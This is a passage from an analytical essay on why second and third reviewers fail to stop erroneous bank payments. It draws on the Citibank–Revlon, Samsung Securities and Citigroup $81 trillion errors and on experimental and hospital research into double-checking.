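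At least one outsider, a fund administrator, noticed too. Early on 12 August, it emailed HPS, an investment manager for some of the lenders, expressing surprise at a full repayment of principal that Citibank's payment notice did not mention. But such records help only if somebody examines them, and six of the ten investment managers whose responses the Second Circuit describes learned of the extra money only when Citibank told them.

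A list of amounts would also need to show where the money was going. Ravi's screenshots showed the right amount, but he assumed the wrong destination. Komischke argues that the final warning should have listed the interest and principal for each creditor and the total of all outgoing transfers, and is confident that the staff would then have cancelled. This seems likely, provided the total covered only money leaving the bank. If it had included transfers to the wash account, the team would have expected to see $902 million. Software could also have compared the outgoing total with the money Revlon had sent, which covered only the interest.

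A reviewer who remembered the manual would probably have caught the error at once, even if they were hurried or less careful than Raj. But people forget exceptions they rarely use. An employee who read the manual two years earlier might remember only that principal goes to the wash account, which is what all three reviewers already thought. It would be safer to put the relevant page next to the entry and have the reviewer tick off each field. That still relies on the manual being right, because even a careful reviewer would have approved the payment if the manual had listed only PRINCIPAL.

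### Whether this was only a training failure

Much of the problem was arguably a lack of training. The rule was in the manual, but three people did not know it, and anyone who did could have stopped the payment. According to BTW Media, Citigroup's annual report for 2020 listed human error by its own employees and a vendor among the main causes, along with limitations in its loan-processing systems.

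Even if poor training was the whole problem at Citibank, the second signature still failed, because banks add reviewers partly in case any one employee is badly trained. The same gap in training would have led the maker, the checker and the approver to the same false belief. Their reviews were therefore not independent, and the second and third people gave no protection against this error.

BTW Media notes that neither the court record nor Citigroup's filing includes training records, so an outsider cannot tell whether the staff never learned the rule, forgot it, or learned a wrong version from colleagues. Fratta had been running the team for eight years by then and still held the false belief. Perhaps the team rarely had to keep principal in the bank this way, so nothing had happened to contradict it.

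Training also works best on misunderstandings that the bank already knows about. After August 2020, Citibank could teach everyone about FRONT and FUND, but it could not teach them about the next confusing field until somebody noticed the problem. A better screen would depend less on this foresight. If Flexcube had offered an option to pay interest only, nobody would have had to record a fictitious repayment and then remember how to stop most of it from leaving the bank.

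Citigroup treated the problem as more than a matter of training. It told shareholders in 2021 that an internal analysis of the Revlon payment had reinforced the need to upgrade its loan operations, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi Says Revlon Debacle Shows Loan Operations Need Overhaul*. The upgrade was already under way when the error happened, so the bank already knew its systems were old.

Some other firms in the industry responded by looking at the number of approvers. In American Banker's *Citi trial puts banks on notice to make sure they're not next*, Renee Kuhl of the loan agency SRS Acquiom said that banks were probably making sure they had enough approvers for payments of various sizes. Her own firm had reviewed its controls to ensure "multiple levels of approvals". This is a reasonable precaution against one person sending a large payment alone, but it would have done little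 to prevent the Revlon error. Citibank already had three levels of approval, and a fourth person with the same screen and the same belief would have approved the payment too.

### When the display itself is false

Citibank's staff misread an accurate screen, but several reviewers can also approve a wrong transaction because the screen is false. This happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025, when thieves took more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. Bybit required at least three people to approve any transfer from its cold wallet, which held cryptocurrency offline. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what these signers saw, so that they unknowingly authorized a different transaction. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports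 that the transaction looked like a routine transfer to an online wallet and that the signers approved it without verifying the full details on their hardware device. A reviewer who had read the manual could have caught Citibank's mistake, but even an expert on Bybit's approval screen could not have detected the fraud from that screen alone.

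## When each reviewer relies on the other

A reviewer who fully understands the screen may still approve a wrong payment because they left part of the work to a colleague, when each reviewer is meant to do the work afresh. The best evidence on how much people rely on each other in this way comes from laboratory experiments and hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before a patient receives it.

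### Four reasons a checker might approve a wrong payment

Suppose the maker in the warehouse payment types $480 million instead of $48 million, and the checker approves it. At least four different things could have happened, though people tend to say that the checker was lazy or that everyone thought somebody else would catch the error.

The checker may have put in less effort than they would have alone, glancing at the amount without counting the zeros. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cymek (2024) recounts in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others.

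Diffusion of responsibility concerns how answerable the checker feels. With three names on a payment, each person may feel that an error would be only partly their fault. This can cause loafing, but a checker who regards the payment as mainly the maker's business might still read every digit out of habit.

A third possibility is that the checker does enough work to find the error but defers to the maker. The checker thinks $480 million looks odd but assumes that the maker, who is more senior or better with the software, must be right.

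Finally, the maker may prime the checker by telling them what to expect, as Ravi's email did before Raj reviewed the Revlon entry. A checker who has just read "$48 million to the seller, ready for approval" may misread 480,000,000 as 48 million. This can happen even to someone who is trying hard and is willing to contradict a superior.

A bank needs to know which of these problems it has. Feedback on each checker's performance might stop loafing, but it would do little for a diligent checker who sees what the maker has led them to expect. Hiding the maker's name would reduce deference, but the checker would still see the maker's figures.

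### Checking after a reliable partner

Loafing is easiest to demonstrate when two people watch the same thing at once. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. When they did not expect individual feedback, those with a partner made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than those working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When they expected feedback on their own performance, those with a partner checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

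Bank reviewers work one after another, so two experiments that Cymek and Dietrich Manzey published in 2022 are closer to how a payment desk works. Participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including checking the quality of the chemicals. Some did this check alone, and others did it as the first or second member of a pair. Neither member reduced their effort when the second could not see the first's ratings. But second members who saw the ratings of a partner who was nearly always right did substantially less checking.

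Cymek notes that these people did not shift the effort they saved to the task that was theirs alone, where it was needed more. They also missed more defects than people who did the whole check alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched blurred images resembling mammograms for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. They had to move a small sharpening tool over each image, which let Cymek record how much of the image they looked at and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Sixty people took part in a blind experiment and 57 in one with visible marks, with about 20 people in each role. The supposed partners were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

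In the experiment with visible marks, each second inspector saw the marks of a fictitious partner who marked every target in the first three quarters of the images. In the last quarter the partner marked nothing, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

| Share of targets found | Blind experiment | Visible marks, last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
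| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% |

Pairs clearly did better than people working alone. Individually, first inspectors, second inspectors and people working alone differed by amounts small enough to be chance, so these experiments do not show that seeing a partner's marks made anyone worse at finding targets. But when marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, a statistically significant drop from the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds.

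Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, averaging 0.4 each compared with 1.6 for people working alone. They seldom marked anything their partner hadn't. They may have been wary of disagreeing with someone who had been right every time. The same habit would be unhelpful in an approver, whose job is to raise queries.

The blind pairs found 71 percent of the targets, close to the figure of about 73 percent (1 − 0.503 × 0.544) expected if the first and second inspectors' misses had been independent. The targets were letters in random places, and several participants found each one, so missing one was largely bad luck. A second person helps a great deal under those conditions. Citibank's reviewers missed the error because they did not know that FRONT and FUND mattered, not by chance.

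Cymek suggests that second inspectors reduced their effort more in 2022 because other tasks competed for their attention. The partner's reliability also seems to matter. In an older experiment by Conte and Jacobs, the second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first person had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. In another experiment, researchers told some participants that they were following a highly experienced colleague, who had in fact found only 66 percent of the flaws. Those participants found as many flaws as a group told nothing about the colleague's experience, apparently because they judged the colleague by the work they saw.

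This is awkward for banks because their makers get nearly every payment right. After seeing hundreds of correct entries, a checker correctly concludes that the maker can be trusted.

A checker can also look at nearly everything and still catch fewer errors after an earlier check. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after an industrial robot that marked the defects it supposedly found. The robot was right about 95 percent of the time but missed five defects near the end. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students following the robot found 3.3. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of each board and rated their effort as high.

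The average miss rate therefore rose from 16 to 34 percent. If a bank's checkers reacted the same way to a very accurate maker, the maker's errors would have to fall by more than half to keep the number of bad payments from rising. Records of how long a checker had the entry open would not reveal the problem, because the students did look.

### Whether the maker relaxes too

If makers take less care because a checker will look, the bank loses some of the protection it had before it required a second signature. This loss matters more when the checker catches fewer errors. If the checker catches 80 percent of errors, makers would have to make five times as many before the bank was worse off than with no checker. If the checker catches only 30 percent, they would have to make only about 43 percent more (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43).

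The laboratory evidence on first inspectors is mostly reassuring. They did not reduce their effort in either of the 2022 experiments or in either of Cymek's in 2024, and expecting a second inspection did not affect detection in the study of flaws. In the 2024 experiment with visible marks, they spent longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Cymek attributes this to their partner being able to see and judge their work. The maker of a payment is in much the same position, because their name is on the entry and the checker can send it back.

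*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Ninety-five percent found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and 49 percent agreed that double-checking means sharing responsibility. Only 15 percent said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30 percent said some of their colleagues did.

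Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that replaced double checks with single ones. Nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and said it made them feel more accountable. This suggests that the second check had made them feel less responsible.

People can feel reassured by a second check and still take as much care, though. Two thirds of the Swiss nurses said a required double check made them particularly vigilant, because they took it as a sign that the drug was dangerous. A bank's six-eye rule could also serve as a warning, at least if it applies to few enough payments that the maker notices it.

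The laboratory sessions lasted about an hour and involved strangers who had just received instructions. A maker who has worked with the same checker for five years may behave differently. If that checker never sends anything back, the maker may stop expecting anyone to judge the work, and would then lose the reason Cymek gives for extra care. There is currently better evidence that the checker relies on the maker than the reverse.

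In six-eye approval, the checker follows a maker who is usually right and precedes an approver who will look again. None of these experiments put anyone in both positions. Cymek lists a third inspector as something still to test and warns that a larger team might loaf more.

### Two nurses at the bedside

Hospitals distinguish between independent and primed double checks. In an independent check, two nurses verify a drug separately, without telling each other what they expect to find. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something, such as the drug's name or dose, before or during the check.

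The most detailed observations come from a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. For each dose, the observers recorded the drug, amount and route, and whether and how a second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the records with the patients' charts to find errors.

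Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, and a flow chart set out what each nurse should do. Nurses double-checked 93.5 percent of them, but only 36 of the checks, covering 1 percent of the doses, were independent. For another 92.5 percent of the doses, one nurse primed the other in at least one step. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none.

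Doses with a double check had 72 errors per 100, and those without a complete one had 71. The rates are high partly because the count included any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and a single dose could have several. About 40 percent of doses had at least one error. After adjusting for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, the estimated odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The potential severity of errors did not differ significantly either.

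The nurses also decided when to skip a required check. If they tended to skip it for doses they were sure about, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, and the comparison would understate what double-checking achieved. The comparison also can't show whether independent checks reduced errors, because the 36 observed were too few to assess. The observations do show that almost no nurses checked independently, even though the hospital's policy explicitly required it.

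Part of the reason is that a primed check is the natural way for two people to check anything. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a newsletter for hospitals, describes two people standing together while one reads out each item and the other nods. Both would say afterwards that they had checked the drug, even though the second person may not have read any of the labels.

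Simulations show in more detail how such checks go wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that were present when the nurses did their double check and had not yet reached the patient. The double check caught none of them. In 14 of the 29 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Dosage was the item checked most often, by 48 percent of staff.

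### What staff say about relying on each other

Armitage's interviews in *Double checking medicines* (2008) help to explain why such checks fail. Armitage examined 991 reports of drug errors at a hospital in northern England and interviewed 40 of its health professionals. Some of the errors had got past a double check, but the hospital did not appear to have investigated how the checking went wrong. Thirty-four interviewees talked at length about double-checking and regarded it as inconsistent. Their explanations fell into four groups: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

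Error reports can't show how often double checks fail, since nobody files one for every correct dose, and people may not know why they missed something. But the staff did recognize more than one kind of reliance. Patient Safety Solutions adds that people sometimes deferred to a colleague for being quick at mental arithmetic rather than for rank, so nobody repeated that colleague's calculations. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question what a senior has prepared.

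In the survey of Swiss nurses by Schwappach and colleagues, 83 percent were confident that they detected every important inconsistency, while 45 percent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check and 28 percent said that the check was often a superficial routine. An employee who believes that checks are often superficial but their own are thorough is unlikely to respond to a memo asking everybody to be more careful.

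### When a second check reduced errors

Other evidence is more favourable to double-checking. Schwappach and colleagues cite a randomized trial in a clinical setting in which single-checking led to 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs administered and double-checking to 2.12, a statistically significant difference. The researchers who ran the trial doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically, because it amounts to less than one error per 1,000 doses. But a bank would be foolish to turn down the same 29 percent reduction in its nine-figure errors.

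A randomized simulation found a larger relative effect. Researchers planted errors in a scenario for 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses and told 21 of the pairs to double-check. Seven of those pairs noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. Double-checking made detection more than three times as common, but two thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the errors. In another study, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses on four adult wards in Finland. Double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error, though the researchers didn't define what counted as a double check.

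Data from the Sydney hospital also provide some support. Policy made double-checking optional for 1,577 of the doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs, and nurses chose to double-check 416 of them.

| Comparison | Without a second check | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial, errors per 1,000 doses | 2.98 | 2.12 |
| Randomized simulation, pairs who noticed planted errors | 2 of 22 | 7 of 21 |
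| Sydney, check required, errors per 100 doses | 71 | 72 |
| Sydney, check optional, errors per 100 doses | 37 | 29 |

The rows are not comparable, since error rates that differ more than a hundredfold must reflect different ways of finding and counting errors. At the Sydney hospital, only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent, so nurses were priming each other there too. Yet doses with these checks had fewer errors than doses without a second check. The gap seemed to come mainly from dose errors, at 17 per 100 doses with a second check and 29 without.

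A likely explanation is that nurses asked for a check when they were unsure. Those with less than two years' experience asked more often. A colleague who hears "I'm not certain I've worked this dose out correctly" knows what to check and has reason to suspect an error. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and people who ask for help may be more careful in general. The researchers adjusted for experience and multitasking but could not adjust for carefulness, so the check itself may account for only part of the benefit.

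Specific questions helped in another simulation, which Patient Safety Solutions describes. White and colleagues gave nurses one of two checklists for administering chemotherapy. Nurses caught more errors of some types when the list named the exact items to compare on the label and the order than when it only had an instruction to check one against the other. A general reminder to "think critically" had almost no effect. Neither list was significantly better for errors in programming the pump.

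*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed thirteen studies, three of them of good quality, and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. One of the three good-quality studies found a significant benefit, another found none, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. Across all the studies, nurses double-checked between 52 and 97 percent of doses. Only three studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review leaves open the possibility that a well-executed double check works.

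Newer results are inconclusive. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checking did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. If double-checking explained the sixfold difference, the units without it should have had the highest odds. Perhaps the units differed in how readily they reported errors.

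Even the good results fall far short of what people expect from a second reviewer. Patient Safety Solutions repeats a calculation by the Canadian branch of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organization, in which independent double checks cut an error rate from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. This 95 percent reduction holds only if the two nurses are independent. The newsletter puts the reduction in the literature at about 30 percent, much the same as in the randomized trial.

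Swain and Guttmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the second check depended on the first. In the trial, about 71 percent of errors survived the second check (2.12 ÷ 2.98). If a nurse checking independently would miss 5 percent of errors, the degree of dependence d would have to be about 0.7, between high and complete dependence, since 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 is about 0.71. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows what the nurses would have missed on their own, and some errors happen after the check, when no checker could catch them. The figure also includes the effect of any relaxing by the first nurse, which the trial cannot separate out because it compared whole procedures.

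### From drug rounds to payment desks

None of these percentages should go into a bank's risk model. The Sydney nurses made errors, many of them minor, in about 40 percent of doses, whereas a payment checker may see hundreds of correct entries before a wrong one. Errors also vary much more in severity in banking. A control that stopped 29 percent of payment errors might stop only small ones, and a single erroneous payment of $900 million that got through would outweigh them all.

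The finding about priming applies better to banks, which may be worse off than hospitals. Policy required the Sydney nurses to check independently, but they did not. In ordinary maker-checker approval, the checker opens the maker's finished entry, so the checker is primed even when everyone follows the procedure.

A blind check would avoid the priming, but it may raise more false alarms. In a Dutch breast-screening programme that Cymek mentions, radiologists who could not see the first reader's result detected marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. For a bank, a false alarm means holding up a correct payment while somebody investigates, which usually costs much less than losing the principal of a loan.

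Banks and hospitals can record that a check took place more easily than they can record how it was done. Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often measure whether staff documented a second check, not whether it was independent. A payment system's log has the same weakness, because it contains two or three user names and when each person clicked. An auditor looking for that kind of evidence in Sydney would have found 93.5 percent compliance.

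Other differences favour the bank. A second nurse usually has to leave other work to do the check, and a third of the Swiss nurses said they often felt distracted when a colleague called them to one. Checking payments can be somebody's main job. The checker and maker can also sit apart, with no one reading figures aloud, and a payment can usually wait an hour, unlike a dose during a resuscitation. But a nurse can look at the syringe and the patient, while a payment checker sees only descriptions.

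Deference probably takes a different form too. A junior checker, like a junior nurse, can hesitate to correct someone senior, but the final approver at a bank is often the most senior of the three, as Fratta was at Citibank. That approver has little to fear from contradicting the maker, but may still defer to the maker's skill, especially if the maker uses the payment software all day and the approver only looks at finished entries.

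Banks should still require a second signature, despite the better results from optional checks, because a dishonest maker would never ask for one. They could also have makers write down anything they were unsure about. In the yen case, a note saying "the form gives no currency, so I assumed dollars" would have led the checker straight to the error. But this only works for errors that the maker suspects. Ravi had no doubts about the Revlon entry, so he would have written nothing.

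## Checking that a payment matches its paperwork versus checking that the amount makes sense

A reviewer can redo the work from scratch, understand the screen and be willing to contradict a colleague, yet still approve a wrong payment because they compared the wrong things. The argument for a second signature rests on each reviewer checking what could be wrong. Whether payment reviewers do this depends largely on the kind of check they perform.

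A matching check compares one record with another, such as the account number on the screen with the one in the customer's instruction. A plausibility check tests whether the amount, unit and effect make sense given what the payment is for. A checker who compares the maker's entry with the instruction, field by field, is doing a matching check.

### How an absurd payment can match all its paperwork

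Suppose a company pays a cleaning firm $4,150.00 a month. One month, the firm leaves out the decimal point and sends an invoice for $415,000. A clerk at the company copies the amount into a payment request, a manager signs the request, and the maker enters the payment.

| What the checker compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Recipient's name on the invoice and the screen | Match |
| Account number in the supplier's file and on the screen | Match |
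| Amount on the invoice, the request and the screen | Match |
| Manager's signature and the list of people allowed to sign | Match |
| This month's amount and the usual amount | 100 times too large |

A matching check can find only errors that arose between the two records. Here the error was in the first record, so every later record contains it. The checker may feel reassured to see $415,000 in three places, but the second and third are copies of the first and add no evidence that the amount is right.

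In the last row, the checker also compares two records, so the two kinds of check are not entirely distinct. It is still a plausibility check because the checker's idea of a sensible amount comes from a source other than this month's invoice.

Plausibility checks have the opposite weakness. If a correct invoice for a month's cleaning is for $4,150 and the maker types $4,510, the amount still looks reasonable, and only a comparison with the invoice will expose the error. The same is true of a reasonable amount sent to the wrong account. A bank therefore needs both kinds of check, but errors in the amount that only a matching check can find tend to be smaller.

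### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported that an employee was working on a rarely used screen whose amount field came pre-filled with 15 zeros, and did not delete them as required.

A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, also missed the error (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

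Either check should have caught this error, so the case is not a pure example of matching without checking plausibility. The employee mistakenly entered $81 trillion instead of $280, so the amounts did not match. The second official may have compared other fields and skipped the amount, or may have hardly looked. Citigroup has not published what it asked that person to compare.

The case is better evidence of how little knowledge a plausibility check sometimes needs. In *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, Lake (2025) puts the bank's market value at about $150 billion, so the credit was about 540 times the bank's value. A reviewer who had never heard of the customer could have rejected it. The third employee may not have known what the payment was for either, since an impossible balance is enough to show that something has gone wrong.

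Citigroup told both reporters that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed". The entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and the bank said its preventative controls would have stopped any money from leaving. This is credible because $81 trillion is thousands of times the largest payment that Fedwire accepts. But that reasoning depends on the amount being absurdly large, and the $894 million that the bank mistakenly sent to Revlon's lenders was small enough to go through.

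Large errors that are not absurd also seem fairly common. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. A near miss is an erroneous payment or credit that the bank processed but fully recovered or reversed. That is about one a month at a single bank, though it is unclear from the totals how many a second person had approved.

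### Samsung Securities' dividend of 1,000 shares

On 6 April 2018, the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities was due to pay its employees a dividend of 1,000 won, a little under a dollar, for each share they held through a company plan. An employee entered 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won. The system credited employees with 2,812,950,000 shares that did not exist, worth about 112 trillion won at the previous day's price, according to Lee's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*. Some employees immediately sold theirs, and the share price fell by almost 12 percent. The cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made a similar unit error in 2026.

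The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects Korean financial firms, said within days that the final approver had passed the entry without checking it. This makes the case weaker evidence about matching, because someone who does not check at all will miss any kind of error. But given the numbers, a hurried matching check might have failed too.

At 1,000 new shares for each share held, the total of 2,812,950,000 new shares implies that the employees held 2,812,950 shares. The correct dividend, at 1,000 won per share, was therefore 2,812,950,000 won. Because only the unit was wrong, an approver who compared either the rates or the totals would have found that the numbers matched.

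A plausibility check would have been easier. DW's *Samsung Securities raided over share blunder* (2018) reported that the new shares came to more than 30 times the number the company had outstanding. According to Aju Daily, 2,018 employees were due a dividend. The average employee should have received about 1.4 million won ($1,300) but instead received shares worth roughly 55 billion won ($52 million).

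The employees who received the shares seem to have seen this easily. Bloomberg's *Samsung Securities CEO Resigns After $105 Billion Stock Blunder* (2018) quotes the FSS as saying in a statement that those who sold knew the shares had reached their accounts wrongly. They could tell from what the entry had done, without needing the dividend instruction.

Korean officials and judges have mostly blamed the firm's controls. The head of the FSS called the error "a problem in the system" rather than simple human error. In 2021, a Seoul court found that the firm had no internal monitoring mechanism for its employee dividend system (The Korea Times, 2021). *'삼성증권 유령배당 사건', 국민연금 일부승소 확정* (최, 2026) reports that in another case, which reached the Supreme Court, the first court found that the firm had designed the system badly and lacked proper internal standards and manuals.

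On 12 August 2026, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about 1.87 billion won to the National Pension Service, a large shareholder. The lower courts had held the firm responsible for its poor controls but not for the negligence of its dividend staff, because they saw no sufficient legal link between that negligence and the fall in the share price. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the staff could have foreseen that employees would be able to sell any shares credited by mistake. The court expects the people who handle such an entry to think about its effect, which comparing digits does not require, but it did not base its ruling on what the approver saw.

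In *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018), South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) responded with a plausibility check: caps on share deposits that involve manual work, with 5 percent of outstanding shares and 6 billion won as examples. If firms applied these caps to each employee's deposit, the average deposit in April 2018 would have been within the first cap, at only about 1.5 percent of the company's shares, but about nine times the second. The FSC also required firms to pay cash and stock dividends through separate systems, which makes it harder to confuse won with shares.

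### Deutsche Bank's gross figure

In June 2015 Deutsche Bank sent about $6 billion to a hedge fund by mistake and got it back the next day. According to the Financial Times, an employee had processed a gross figure instead of a net one.

When two firms trade heavily with each other, the total one owes can be far larger than the net amount due. Suppose a bank owes a fund $6 billion from one set of currency trades and the fund owes the bank $5.95 billion from another. If they have agreed to settle the difference, the bank should pay only $50 million. If an employee enters $6 billion instead, a checker who looks for that figure in the trading records will find it next to the right client's name and the right date.

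Nobody appears to have published an official finding on who reviewed the Deutsche Bank payment or what they compared, so the case carries less weight than the Revlon payment, where a judge heard the evidence. It does illustrate a different kind of error from Samsung's. The digits and the unit can both be right even though somebody has picked the wrong line of the record.

| Case | Intended | Entered | Would comparing the digits catch it? | Knowledge needed to see that the amount was wrong |
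|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | Yes | Almost none |
| Samsung Securities, 2018 | 1,000 won per share | 1,000 shares per share | No | Roughly how many shares the company has |
| Deutsche Bank, 2015 | A net amount | A gross amount of about $6 billion | Not if the checker compared it with the gross figure | That the two sides were settling the difference |

### Why people find matching easier

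A bank may not solve the problem by telling its checkers to think about each payment instead of comparing fields. An experiment on railway control suggests that they would find this harder.

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs on a 32-minute simulation with interruptions. Their main job was to identify trains on the wrong route. The experiment compared pairs who checked independently with pairs who checked together. It also compared matching tasks with tasks that required "critical analysis and assimilation", in which participants had to combine information and reason about it.

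Participants identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they collaborated. This fits the hospital evidence that two people who check together can mislead each other. Participants were also more accurate at matching than at critical analysis. Interruptions were not associated with performance, which is mildly surprising because many nurses complain of them, but half an hour in a simulator differs greatly from a day on a payment desk.

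A checker who is right 99 percent of the time about whether two figures agree will still miss every error in which they do agree, so the higher accuracy of matching is not a reason to rely on it alone. The result does mean that a bank should expect plausibility checks to miss a larger share of the errors they could find than matching checks do. It would be unwise to replace one with the other.

A bank could instead give the two jobs to different people. Audit firms already work roughly this way. A junior auditor records tests and conclusions in working papers, a senior auditor reviews them, and a manager reviews them again.

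Ramsay's *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1994) compared how well audit seniors and managers found errors in workpapers. Seniors were more accurate at finding mechanical errors, such as a figure that disagrees with another page, while managers were more accurate at finding conceptual errors, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

A second review can add more when a manager follows a senior than when another senior does, because two seniors would tend to miss the same conceptual errors, which managers are better at finding. But the managers were worse at finding mechanical errors, so a firm that relied only on its most experienced people would miss some of the mismatches that seniors catch.

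Professions can differ in a similar way. In the *Opioid Room of Horrors* simulation, nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy. An allergy is also written in the patient's record, so the division is not exactly between matching and plausibility, but it does suggest that people look for the errors they have learned to worry about in their own work.

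Ramsay's result does not show whether the managers did better because of their experience or because they saw catching conceptual errors as their job. If experience made the difference, a bank would need different approvers, but otherwise it could get much of the benefit by changing the approver's instructions.

Citibank made little use of either possibility. The only detail Fratta mentioned in his reply on the Revlon payment was that the principal was going to the wash account, which Ravi and Raj had already covered. The bank might have made better use of his seniority by asking him how much money should leave the bank that evening and why.

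### Why procedures drift towards matching

Plausibility checks can catch such large errors, but banks do not rely on them more, probably in large part because matching suits everyone involved. This is an argument from incentives more than from evidence, since there is little direct research on how payment procedures change over time.

A new employee can learn in a morning to check an account number against a form, and can then do it in a few seconds. Judging whether $6 billion is a sensible amount for a particular hedge fund on a particular day might require a call to the trading desk, which may not welcome it.

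Checking that a payment matches its paperwork is also easy to document. A checker can tick a box to confirm that the amount agrees with the instruction, and an auditor can pick fifty payments and test whether the ticks were right. A box marked "amount appears reasonable" is much harder to audit, because the auditor would have to form an independent view of what was reasonable. A bank that adds an item to its checklist after every audit or incident will tend to add items that somebody can verify.

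Matching is also easy to defend afterwards. If the cleaning firm receives $415,000, the checker can produce an invoice for $415,000 and say, accurately, that they followed the procedure and somebody else made the error. A checker who holds up a payment on a hunch has no such defence. Most of these hunches will be wrong, because most payments are correct, and each wrong one delays a customer and makes the checker a little less credible. So even a checker who thinks an amount looks odd has a reason to approve it if the paperwork matches.

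High-hazard industries also rely on two-person and independent checks. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides observe that these checks keep appearing in complex systems and that companies sometimes formally count them when arguing that a plant is safe. They write that confidence in the checks persists despite a lack of supporting evidence. People who review AI-written code can also fall back on generic checks that would suit any program.

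In the Swiss survey by Schwappach and colleagues, 18 percent of nurses said double-checking gives a false sense of safety, but only 7 percent thought there were too many checks. Staff may doubt that a check does much and still prefer to have it, particularly if they can point to it later.

Matching is still useful. It would have caught Citigroup's extra zeros, and it is a good defence against a thief who changes an account number. It also limits a checker's discretion, which customers may appreciate. If staff could hold any payment they found strange, they would hold many for poor reasons.

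A bank can reduce the drift by recording the plausibility check too. For example, the checker could write down the expected amount and its source before opening the maker's entry. The auditor can then test whether the source was good, and a checker who was wrong for a sensible reason can show what that reason was.

### When the checker does not know what the amount should be

Checkers often have no way of knowing what amount to expect. Someone in the payments department of a large bank handles payments for thousands of customers and has met none of them. Property payments of $48 million and $480 million are both ordinary. A checker who knows only the recipient, the amount and a reference number can do little more than compare them with the instruction, so it may be unfair to blame that person for not doing more.

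This is a good objection to many plausibility checks, but it does not cover the most extreme errors. A reviewer can doubt a credit larger than the bank, or a dividend of 30 times as many shares as the company has, without knowing the customer. The reviewers knew enough to stop those errors but were not required to apply that knowledge.

The objection is much stronger for errors in the middle. The $894 million that Citibank sent to Revlon's lenders was a plausible amount for a full repayment, and was wrong only because nobody meant to repay the loan in full. A bank that deals with large hedge funds may also properly send billions of dollars to one of them.

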